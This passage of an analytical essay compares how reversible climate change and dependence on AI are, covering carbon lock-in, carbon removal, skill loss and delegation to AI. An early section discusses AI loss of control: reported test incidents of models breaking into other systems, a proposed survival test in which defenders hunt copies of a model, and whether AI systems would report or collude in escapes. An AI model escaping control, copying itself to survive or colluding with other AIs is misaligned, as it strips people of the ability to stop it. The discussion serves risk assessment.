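Koçak and colleagues address recovery more directly. In interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, they found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. One podcast's guests are not a fair sample of experts, so these totals are weak evidence of opinion in the field. The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy is more useful. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues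 classify these as disagreements about forecasts and causes, which evidence could in principle resolve.

### Evidence that people could regain control

The best evidence that a loss of control is recoverable would be cases in which a system acted to stay out of control and people stopped it anyway. The 2026 incidents, in which models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, provide only limited evidence of this kind, partly because people had disabled some of the guardrails. A stronger test would put a capable model in a large, isolated replica of a real network, instruct it to survive, and measure how long defenders took to find and remove every copy of the model. The defenders should not know where the model started and should have to keep hospitals and power stations running throughout.

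Even a perfect record would leave considerable doubt. If defenders succeeded in all of 30 independent tests, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The tests would also cover only existing models, whereas the permanence argument is about more capable ones.

LeCun's view would look stronger if independently developed AI systems reliably reported one another's attempts to escape, even when they could gain by cooperating. Engineers could also list the steps in making chips and electricity that still need people, and check each year whether the list was getting shorter. As long as some essential step needed willing human workers, an AI system could not hold power without them.

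The trend in recovery times may be more informative than the number of successful recoveries. If defenders needed an hour to remove one generation of models, a day for the next and a month for the one after that, they would have succeeded every time, but there would be good reason to doubt that they would keep succeeding.

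## The view that institutions hold both in place

Some economists and political scientists think climate change and AI are hard to reverse mainly because people build factories, laws, careers and habits around fossil fuels and AI. They point to path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later ones much harder. They doubt that physics or software is the main obstacle, because a company can cancel its AI subscription in an afternoon and governments have known for decades how to generate electricity without coal.

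The climate evidence supports this view in one respect. Since the temperature roughly levels off once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, nearly all further warming depends on how long people keep burning fossil fuels. Physics doesn't explain why they keep burning them, though it does explain why past warming lasts. On this view, people would lose control of AI gradually, not through the sudden seizure of power that Bostrom and Yampolskiy fear. They would keep the legal right to switch AI systems off while losing the practical ability to do without them.

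### How an early lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of how this happens. He modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns.

In a simple version, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. A customer adds up two things:

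Value of a technology = personal taste + r × (number of earlier users)

Suppose a customer's taste is worth 10 units and each earlier user adds 1 unit, so r = 1. While A and B are nearly level, people follow their tastes and the lead changes at random. But once A is 11 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow. On average, one of the two gains an 11-user lead by chance after 121 customers.

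The lead is then an absorbing state, unless someone intervenes from outside. At a lead of 11, a subsidy of just over 1 unit would get the next customer who prefers B to choose it. A thousand customers later, the subsidy would have to exceed 1,001 units. Arthur therefore concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily change a locked-in path, and that the winner isn't necessarily the more efficient technology.

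Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, describes returns as following an S-shaped curve, increasing at first and diminishing as the market fills up. He lists four sources of increasing returns. Mass production spreads fixed costs over more units, experience improves the product, popularity reassures buyers that the product will last, and a larger network makes the product more useful to each member.

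Lock-in that comes from a network can end quickly if all its members switch together. As the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains, a railway gains more from a track gauge (the distance between the rails) when more of its neighbours use it. No single railway in the American South could sensibly abandon the region's wide gauge. But in 1886, the companies agreed on a date and moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track within about two days.

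### Carbon lock-in

Unruh applied these ideas to fossil fuels. In 1885, the petrol engine seemed the least promising replacement for the horse because it was noisier, dirtier and more dangerous than steam or electricity. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and petrol cars also benefited from luck, such as when towns closed the horse troughs where steam cars took on water. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper and better, while roads, filling stations and public agencies grew up around them. Unruh calls this kind of combination of technologies and institutions a "techno-institutional complex". He describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent.

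*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) divides the problem into equipment, institutions and behaviour. Equipment lasts a long time. Coal power stations can run for more than 50 years, and buildings typically last 20 to 30 years in China but over a century in Australia. Some street layouts, which affect how far people have to travel, have survived for hundreds or thousands of years, as long as much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air.

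Old equipment also has a price advantage because its owner has already paid for it. It competes on fuel and upkeep alone, whereas a replacement must also cover the cost of construction. Suppose an old coal station costs $30 to run and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour, while a new wind farm costs $60 in all. The owner will switch only if a carbon tax exceeds about $33 a tonne, even though wind might be cheaper than a new coal station. Seto and colleagues cite estimates of up to $100 a tonne for replacing coal stations early, and over $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars.

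Institutional lock-in is more deliberate. Companies that profit from fossil fuels lobby for favourable rules, which bring in more money for lobbying. Seto and colleagues point out that lock-in isn't a failure for those who benefit from it. The same process can protect cleaner technologies. A German law that guaranteed payments for renewable electricity created an industry, which then helped defeat attempts to repeal the law.

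### Emissions from equipment that already exists

Researchers measure the lock-in of equipment by its committed emissions, the carbon dioxide it would release if its owners ran it for its expected life. In Science Times' *Meeting global climate goals may require the abolishment of fossil fuel power plants* (2019), Steven Davis, who co-wrote one estimate, says the aim was to see what would happen if people had stopped adding fossil-fuel equipment in 2018. According to Envirotec's *Committed fossil fuel emissions could jeopardize international climate goals* (2019), the researchers assumed that power stations and industrial boilers would run for about 40 years and cars for 15.

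A 2010 estimate put committed emissions at 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's latest assessment, from 2022, puts them at about 660 billion tonnes from 2018 onwards, with a range of 460 to 890 billion. The total rises to about 850 billion if companies also build the power stations planned at the time.

Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) estimates that people can emit only another 170 billion tonnes and still limit warming to 1.5 °C. It also reports that fossil emissions reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. Since no earlier year was higher, the total for 2018 to 2025 can't have been more than about 305 billion tonnes. Even if all of that came from equipment that existed in 2018, the same equipment would still have some 355 billion tonnes to emit, about twice the remaining budget. Newer equipment would add to this.

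These figures depend heavily on how long owners keep their equipment running. Seto and colleagues report that the world's existing power stations would emit 98 billion tonnes over 20-year lives, 307 billion over 40-year lives and 578 billion over 60-year lives. The chemistry of carbon dioxide is the same in all three cases, and only the owners' decisions about when to close the stations differ. This comparison is the best numerical support for the view that institutions matter more than physics.

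### How Britain gave up coal

Britain broke one part of its carbon lock-in quickly. Coal supplied about 40% of its electricity in 2012, and its last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on September 30, 2024.

Several policies brought this about. European pollution rules forced owners to clean up their oldest power stations or close them. From 2013, Britain charged power stations for carbon dioxide on top of the European carbon price, and by 2015 the two totalled roughly $35 a tonne. Subsidies paid for wind farms, and in 2015 the government announced it would end coal power within ten years.

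That carbon price was far below $100 because the conditions were unusually good. Most of the coal stations dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners had already recovered the cost of building them. Existing gas stations had enough spare capacity to replace them. Coal mining had lost most of its workers and political influence decades earlier. Customers also didn't have to change their habits, because electricity from wind or gas works the same as electricity from coal.

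Britain's exit from coal shows that lock-in can end within about a decade, but it is weaker evidence about cars or home heating, where millions of households have to replace their own equipment. It also left Britain with gas-fired power stations that have committed emissions of their own. In other cases, a shock has helped end lock-in. Unruh (2002) argued that escaping carbon lock-in may require forces from outside the system, and the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Breaking the habit of fossil fueled development* gives the 1973 oil embargo as an example. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, France raised nuclear power from 25% to 75% of its electricity between 1980 and 2012. Britain faced the same shocks but went only from 12% to 19%, so a shock alone doesn't determine how a country responds.

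### Skills that people stop using

People could come to depend on AI even though it has no equivalent of a 50-year-old boiler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human work. If AI replaced that work, people could lose influence over all three, even if no AI system ever tried to take power. The paper argues that this loss could become "effectively irreversible".

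One mechanism they describe begins before AI can do a job well. If people expect AI to take over translation, students choose other subjects and agencies stop training beginners. The resulting shortage of translators gives customers another reason to use AI.

People who already have a skill may also lose it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported possible evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. This was a fall of 6 percentage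 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that AI eroded the doctors' skills, because nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. When they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original rate. If lost skill were the only change, AI would probably have made up for more of it.

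Randomised experiments give firmer results, though they concern learning rather than forgetting. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than other students in mathematics practice, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, against 67% for those without one.

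Budzyń and colleagues didn't test whether detection rates recovered after a period without AI, so their study doesn't show whether the loss of skill is reversible. Aviation offers a partial answer, since pilots have relied on automation for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact even if they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing failed instruments. If this applies elsewhere, judgement may fade sooner than physical technique.

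Psychologists have also known since the nineteenth century that people relearn material faster than they first learned it. That helps a doctor who is out of practice but not a trainee who never learned to work without AI. If careers last 40 years and a profession's members are evenly spread in age, half of those who can work without AI will have retired 20 years after the profession stops teaching people to do so, and all of them after 40.

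### Fallbacks that no longer exist

To return to its old methods, an organisation needs skilled people and the forms, offices, suppliers and working hours that went with those methods, which it will usually have cut to save money. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "irreversible entanglement" for a stage at which essential services can't be separated from AI "without risking collapse". They compare it to the power grid, which people could technically switch off, but only with immense harm.

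Outages give a first measure of how far this has gone. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that share trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down, especially for companies with recent news. Some investors evidently waited or gave up when they couldn't use it to interpret announcements.

Italy provided a longer test when its data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first analysis, of over 8,000 people, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their later analysis, of more than 36,000 people, found that experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Many Italians used tools to get around the block.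 The programmers did not depend heavily on ChatGPT, but it was only four months old at the time, so the result may be weak evidence about programmers who have since stopped writing most of their own code.

A customer who loses one AI service can often use another, as Notion did during the June 2026 withdrawal. But a second supplier is little help against a fault or legal order that affects both. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, made both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unavailable to many users for several hours.

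### Competition and political influence

A firm may see the danger and still be unable to afford a reserve of staff trained to work without AI. Suppose the reserve costs 5% of revenue in an industry where profits are 3%. A firm that pays for it makes a loss unless its rivals do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues expect managers who refuse to rely on AI to fall behind managers who rely on it, and they extend the argument to armies. No government wants to remove AI from its defences while its rivals keep it in theirs.

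The firms could escape together, as the southern railways did. A regulator could require all of them to keep a reserve, as banking regulators require banks to hold capital. Coordination is harder between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI to protect human influence, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

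Political influence could make the dependence harder to reverse. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given citizens bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens' consent less. Even state support for people who had lost their jobs to AI could make matters worse, because they would depend on the state, and the state would depend on AI profits to pay them.

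The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Retired people in many countries no longer work but still have considerable political influence because they vote. Economic usefulness is one of several sources of power, and the argument holds only if all of them weaken.

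### Whether people could take decisions back

The question became public in November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both supported keeping humans in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

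Amodei's distinction between tasks and government matters for reversibility. A passenger can take over from an AI driver if the car still has a steering wheel and the passenger can drive. Taking back the running of a tax system would be harder. But tasks and government may be hard to separate, because a government consists largely of tasks. If AI drafts the laws, assesses the taxes and advises the ministers, people could lose most of their control without anyone deciding to transfer it.

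A legislature could write into law that it may withdraw any power it gives to AI. That would help, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether delegation can be reversed in practice, rather than whether people keep a nominal right to end it. For example, Britain had a clear right to leave the European Union and used it, but leaving took more than three years from the 2016 referendum. Britain had not negotiated its own trade agreements for over 40 years, so it had to build up a staff of negotiators and hired its chief trade negotiation adviser from New Zealand. If every country had delegated the same decisions to AI, there might be no country left with experienced people to hire.

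To revoke the transfer, people would also have to notice that something was wrong. Voters can judge a driverless car by its crashes, but they may have no independent way to judge an economic policy if AI also produces the statistics and the commentary. The transfer would be easiest to revoke if people kept making some of the same decisions themselves, so they could compare the results.

### Resistance and reserves

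The main objection to these gradual scenarios is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise against AI as they have against earlier technologies. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He thinks many of the workers now affected are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

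The point about different speeds seems stronger than the point about resistance. A country that adopted AI slowly would preserve skills that others could hire and institutions they could copy. Resistance is less reliable. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička himself notes that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss how AI surveillance could make protest less effective, so their scenario doesn't ignore resistance. The dispute is largely about timing, because resistance is most likely to work while employers still need the people who are resisting.

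A more practical reply is that organisations can prepare. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest independent fallback systems, retained experts and rehearsed transitions, all of which make it easier to interrupt an AI system. Hospitals already keep generators for power cuts, and airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. A hospital could have its doctors perform one colonoscopy in five without AI. This would preserve some skill, but if the AI does find more adenomas, more would be missed in the patients examined without it. Perhaps the hospital could avoid this by having a doctor examine first and the AI check afterwards.

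Organisations can use these measures to avoid dependence, but they may not adopt them. A reserve costs money every year and is useful only in a crisis that may never come. Hospitals keep generators partly because regulators require them.

### How the two kinds of lock-in compare

| | Carbon lock-in | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| How long the assets last | About 15 years for cars, 40 or more for coal stations, over 100 for some buildings | A few years for chips and models, about 40 for a trained person's career |
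| Cost of replacement | Up to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide for coal stations, over $1,000 for cars | Low for a switch to another model, mostly unmeasured for a return to human work |
| Who gains from staying | Fuel producers, owners of equipment, users of cheap energy | AI developers, employers with lower wage bills, users, governments |
| Effect of time | Equipment wears out, and its owners have to choose again | Trained people retire, and their skills go with them |

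The last row may matter most. Coal stations are easier to give up when they are old, as Britain's were, but AI becomes harder to give up as the people who can work without it retire. If people stopped investing, carbon lock-in would therefore fade over several decades, while dependence on AI would deepen.

The replacements for fossil fuels and AI also differ. Wind power can do nearly everything for customers that coal power did, and a country can switch without accepting a lower standard of living. Someone who gives up AI may get slower and worse work for more money, and this sacrifice will grow as AI improves, even if nobody's skills decline. By contrast, solar panels and batteries have tended to make it cheaper to give up fossil fuels.

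AI's beneficiaries are also harder to separate from everyone else. Fossil-fuel companies are a recognisable interest group, and governments can compensate their workers and regions, but many of the people who gain from AI might themselves one day want to withdraw from it.

In some respects, physics still matters at least as much as path dependence. When Britain closed its last coal power station, the carbon dioxide from 142 years of coal power stayed in the air. Ending carbon lock-in stops people from adding to the damage, whereas ending a dependence on AI might restore most of what they had lost. The view is therefore better at explaining why people fail to stop than at explaining what remains after they do.

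### Signs that dependence is becoming irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends without supervision, and labour's share of the economy, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. These figures would measure how much people use AI, but not whether they could stop. A firm might use AI for everything and still be able to return to human work within a week.

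A direct measure would compare how long each essential service would take to return to an acceptable standard without AI with how long its users could endure the disruption. If a hospital needed six months to retrain its staff but could postpone operations for only three weeks, it could not in practice withdraw from AI, even if its contracts allowed it to. The change would be irreversible on the timescale that mattered to its patients, even if it could be reversed over a longer period.

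Organisations could estimate the first recovery time through drills, in which a randomly chosen department works without AI for a week and measures its output and errors each day. The department should not use other AI suppliers during the drill, since they might all fail together. Repeating the drill every year would show whether recovery was getting slower. For skills, researchers could extend the Polish study by randomly assigning some doctors to several months without AI and recording whether their detection rates returned to the old level and how long that took.

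The cost of keeping a reserve would also be informative. If insurers or customers paid extra for services that could run without AI, firms could afford to keep staff trained to work without it. If firms kept cutting their reserves even after damaging outages, that would suggest that competitive pressure outweighed their caution. A profession's training figures would give an earlier warning, because if fewer people learn to work without AI this year, fewer experts will be available for the next 40 years.

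## Whether people could reverse climate change deliberately

People could take some of the carbon dioxide they have emitted back out of the air. A fair comparison with AI has to include this, because AI seems easy to reverse only if we count human repair. If we also count it for the climate, the climate's recovery time depends on forests, machines and money as well as chemistry.

### How people take carbon dioxide out of the air

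Carbon dioxide removal means deliberately taking the gas out of the air and storing it durably. The removal must also come on top of what nature does anyway, as Geden, Gidden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a report on the subject. The growth of a wild forest therefore doesn't count. A filter on a coal station's chimney doesn't count either, because it only prevents new emissions.

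Planting trees is the oldest method of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Another is to heat plant waste with little oxygen, which produces biochar, a charcoal that decays slowly in soil. In bioenergy with carbon capture, a facility burns or ferments crops for energy and pumps the resulting carbon dioxide underground. Direct air capture uses chemicals that bind carbon dioxide from the air and release it for burial. In enhanced weathering, farmers spread crushed rock on fields to speed up the natural reaction between rock and carbon dioxide.

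The current amounts in the table come from *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), and the costs come from *Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026). The costs are rough, and those for forests and biochar are estimates for large-scale or future use.

| Method | Carbon dioxide removed per year (million tonnes) | Cost per tonne | Typical storage time |
|---|---|---|---|
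| New and restored forests | 2,200 | $5–53 | Decades to centuries |
| Biochar | 1.46 | $70–360 | Centuries, with some decay |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | 0.51 | $15–400 | Over 10,000 years |
| Enhanced weathering | 0.004 | $50 to over $300 | Over 10,000 years |
| Direct air capture | Less than 0.1 | $400–2,500 | Over 10,000 years |

Forests account for 99.9% of carbon dioxide removal, and only about one tonne in 4,000 is stored deep underground. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels warms the world for millennia, while a forest can burn down. If fire, drought or farming destroyed 0.5% of the remaining new forest each year and nobody replanted it, about 61% would be left after a century and less than 1% after a thousand years. Some scientists therefore think that only storage lasting at least 1,000 years can balance fossil emissions. Others think that shorter storage still helps. Of 27 standards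 that Geden and colleagues mention, more than half require storage for only 10 to 50 years.

Underground storage is much safer, though it still needs monitoring. An Illinois plant that accounts for most of the world's carbon removal through bioenergy stopped injecting carbon dioxide for nearly a year from October 2024, after its operators detected fluid moving in the storage rock.

### How much removal would cool the world

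The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by 0.45 °C. If removal works like emission in reverse, then:

Removal needed for 0.1 °C of cooling = 1,000 × 0.1 / 0.45 ≈ 222 billion tonnes

This agrees with the 220 billion tonnes in the Grantham Institute's *Overconfidence in overshoot* (2023). The IPCC's likely range for the warming, 0.27 to 0.63 °C, gives about 160 to 370 billion tonnes. One climate model used in *Permafrost carbon release scales linearly with overshoot warming mediated by AMOC tipping* (2026), by Steinert, Schwinger and colleagues, implies about 290 billion tonnes.

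All these figures are for net removal, so people must first remove enough to offset any remaining emissions. Today's removal equals only 5% of emissions, so it slows warming but doesn't cool the planet. The next table shows how long 0.1 °C of cooling would take at various removal rates from *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). The last column is for a case where people still emit 3 billion tonnes a year from activities such as flying and making cement.

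| Removal per year (billion tonnes) | Years for 0.1 °C if emissions are zero | Years if 3 billion tonnes of emissions remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (methods other than forestry and similar land use, today) | 110,000 | Never |
| 2.2 (all methods, today) | 100 | Never |
| 3.6 (countries' pledges for 2050) | 61 | 367 |
| 8.75 (most ambitious scenarios for 2050) | 25 | 38 |

Even the last row may be optimistic. Edwards and colleagues report that removal accounts for up to a fifth of the effort to reach net zero in scenarios compatible with the Paris Agreement. A fifth of today's emissions is nearly 9 billion tonnes a year. If emissions remained at that level, the whole 8.75 billion tonnes of removal would go towards stopping the warming, leaving none to reverse it.

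*10 Years After the Paris Agreement* (Sundvor, 2026) puts the lowest peak in warming in current scenarios at about 1.7 °C. Getting from there to 1.5 °C would mean removing about 440 billion tonnes of CO2, or 9 billion a year for 50 years. Returning to the temperature of 1850 would mean removing more than 3,700 billion. Fuss and colleagues think that perhaps 1,000 billion tonnes of underground storage is usable in practice, enough for about 0.45 °C of cooling. The theoretical capacity is ten times larger, and some removal methods don't need underground storage, but reversing a small overshoot would still be much more manageable than reversing all of global warming.

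Removing enough carbon dioxide to cool the planet would be enormously expensive but conceivable. Fuss and colleagues cite a forecast that the cost of direct air capture could fall to $100–600 a tonne once companies use it on a very large scale. At $200 a tonne, 0.3 °C of cooling would cost $132 trillion, or about $2.6 trillion a year over 50 years. That is roughly what the world now spends on its armed forces. Forests would cost far less per tonne, but by some estimates they could sustainably remove no more than an extra 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

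### Why the ocean and land give carbon back

The ocean and land slowed the rise in carbon dioxide by absorbing some of it, and they also slow its fall when people remove it from the air. The sea surface then holds more of the gas than is in balance with the air above, so it releases some. On land, plants lose part of the extra growth that the gas had given them, while dead wood and soil keep releasing carbon as they decay.

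*An inter-model assessment of the role of direct air capture* cites simulations in which people removed 491 billion tonnes. The ocean released 51 billion tonnes (10% of the amount removed) when the removal took 30 years, and 95 billion (19%) when it took 10. These figures exclude the land.

The 220 billion tonnes already allows for the sinks, so adding this 10–19% would count their effect twice. The estimate is based on the warming per tonne emitted, and the ocean and land have absorbed about half of what people emitted. It therefore assumes that they will release carbon in the same proportion as they absorbed it. That may be wrong, and nobody can check it against experience, because modern societies have never removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted. Sundvor also reports that climate change has reduced the ocean's uptake by about 7% over the past decade and the land's by 25%. If the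 sinks keep weakening, people will have to remove more carbon dioxide.

### What returns after an overshoot

The global average temperature is the easiest part of the climate to restore. *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions* notes that in model experiments, many other aspects of climate change are also largely reversible if warming doesn't cross certain thresholds. But a world that has warmed past 1.5 °C and cooled back to it still differs from one that never exceeded it.

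Some of the differences are regional. Schleussner and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, compared overshoot with steady warming in two climate models. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat north, weakened as the world warmed and recovered late. In one model, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a time and then warmed again. Tropical rain belts also shifted. Farmers in northern Europe could therefore face two changes of climate that would be hard to predict from the global average temperature.

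Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, holds roughly 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon in dead plants. Once it thaws, microbes turn some of this carbon into carbon dioxide and methane, and natural processes would take centuries to millennia to put it back. In a July 2026 study, Steinert and colleagues measured the loss against "degree-years", the extra warming multiplied by how long it lasts. In their three models, permafrost loses between 11 and 21 billion tonnes of carbon per 100 degree-years, with a full range of 3 to 43. On this measure, a short, hot overshoot releases as much carbon as a long, mild one with the same total degree-years.

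If the world averaged 0.3 °C above its target for a century (30 degree-years), permafrost would release about 12 to 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Removing that much would take five to ten years at today's rate, but the emissions would add only about 0.01 °C of warming. The loss of permafrost carbon would be fairly small, though irreversible by any ordinary standard.

A weaker AMOC would reduce the loss of permafrost carbon by cooling the north. In the overshoot simulations, it cut the release by 40–57%. The AMOC lost 48–76% of its strength while emissions continued, then slowly recovered to a little below its original level. The model is unusually sensitive, and even its mildest scenario reaches nearly 2 °C of warming. Schleussner and colleagues, who used the same model, point out that their simulations leave out extra meltwater from Greenland, which might prevent the AMOC from recovering.

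Sea level rise is the most serious loss, because the deep ocean stays warm and the ice sheets keep retreating. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that every century spent above 1.5 °C adds about 40 cm to sea level by 2300, on top of about 80 cm without any overshoot, so two centuries would double the rise. Cooling would still be worthwhile, because the sea would rise about 40 cm less by 2300 if the temperature fell slowly after its peak than if it stayed there. ICCI's *Overshoot and the Cryosphere* (2026) adds that some glaciers and sea ice would begin to regrow within decades to centuries of a return to 1.5 °C.

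Deaths from heatwaves during the overshoot cannot be undone. Schleussner and colleagues also expect damage to education and economic growth, mostly in poor countries, that would not automatically reverse when the temperature came back down.

### Reflecting sunlight

People could cool the world much faster by reflecting sunlight, an idea called solar geoengineering. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would spray sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, where they would form tiny reflective particles. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo also put sulphur into the stratosphere, and it cooled the world by about half a degree the following year.

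Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, but the carbon dioxide causing the warming would stay in the air and keep making the sea more acidic. The particles would also fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying. If they masked 1 °C of warming and a war then stopped the flights for good, most of that degree would return within a decade or two. The world now warms by about a quarter of a degree per decade, so people and wildlife would have far less time to adapt than they do today.

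Supporters see solar geoengineering as a way to limit the damage of an overshoot while carbon dioxide removal catches up. Steinert and colleagues note that if it worked, less permafrost carbon would escape. But replacing 0.5 °C of artificial cooling would require removing 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would take 220 years at a net 5 billion tonnes a year. Schleussner and colleagues likewise warn of a commitment lasting several centuries.

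Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that countries could probably prevent a sudden return of the warming. The particles would linger for months, which would give other countries time to restart the flights, and several countries could keep spare equipment. This seems right for a brief interruption but is less reassuring over 220 years, during which many governments would rise and fall. The flights would be as easy to stop as a closed AI model, but stopping them would be dangerous once the world had come to depend on them.

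### Whether to count on removal

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) argued for reversal in its September 2026 report *Limiting Overshoot*. According to Common Dreams, the best case is now that warming peaks at 1.8 °C and then declines, which could bring it back to 1.5 °C this century. Debra Roberts, who co-wrote the report, told Carrier Management (2026) that countries' ambition will determine "whether overshoot lasts for decades or lasts for millennia". The Free Press Journal reports that UNEP thinks carbon removal can credibly bring warming back down only if the peak stays well below 2 °C.

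Optimists can also point to the growth of newer methods (those other than forestry and similar uses of land), which averaged 36% a year from 2020 to 2025. If that rate continued until 2050, these methods would remove about 4.4 billion tonnes a year. Solar panels went through a similar period of rapid growth while they were still expensive, and their price fell as manufacturers gained experience.

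Carbon180, a group that campaigns for carbon removal, is too optimistic in suggesting that today's capacity may be enough to return to 1.5 °C if warming stays below 1.7 °C. At the current 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, reversing 0.2 °C of warming would take 200 years, even if none of that removal had to offset new emissions. Falling methane levels might shorten that, but probably not to a few decades.

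Critics think relying on removal is reckless because the promise of it makes it easier to delay cutting emissions. If the removal then fails, the extra warming remains. Schleussner and colleagues used 2,237 versions of a simple climate model to test a plan intended to peak near 1.5 °C without any net removal. In a quarter of them, the climate was more sensitive than the plan assumed, and returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 required more than about 400 billion tonnes of net removal. A plan that already uses all the available removal would have no spare capacity to do this.

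Even a successful reversal may come too late to help people plan. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that the prospect of cooling would affect what a town builds only if the town planned at least 50 years ahead, and few adaptation plans look that far. Either way, the town would need defences for peak warming.

The two sides partly agree. UNEP wants rapid emission cuts as well as removal, though Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) objects that UNEP's report barely mentions phasing out fossil fuels. Schleussner and colleagues want the world to build several hundred billion tonnes of removal capacity, but as insurance against bad luck. They disagree mainly about whether governments should count on this capacity when deciding how much to emit now. On present evidence, the critics have the better argument, because governments can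 cut emissions with existing equipment, while the removal industry is about a thousandth of the necessary size.

### Early tests of removal

In the most ambitious scenarios that Edwards and colleagues assess, the newer methods remove 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. Companies have announced projects that would remove 42 million tonnes a year by then, but projects now operating or under construction would remove only 8.4 million, and in recent years companies have built about a fifth of what they planned. Starting from 8.4 million tonnes, the industry would have to grow by 27% a year for 20 years to remove even a billion tonnes a year.

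Prices from working plants would be more informative than forecasts. If direct air capture still cost over $400 a tonne after a tenfold expansion, there would be much less reason to hope that it will become cheap the way solar panels did. If the cost fell below $200, the main obstacle would be finding someone willing to pay.

Getting someone to pay for removal may be the hardest obstacle. Today most demand for the newer methods comes from companies that want to balance their own emissions, and Microsoft alone has bought 82% of the credits. To cool the world, someone would have to pay to remove more than is still being emitted, and most of that excess would come from the emissions of people who are now dead. Denmark aims to remove more than it emits by 2050, but it is a small country. If several large emitters wrote such targets into law and began paying to meet them, that would be better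 evidence that people will reverse an overshoot than any model of whether they could.

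## Whether an AI in wide use could be stopped in an emergency

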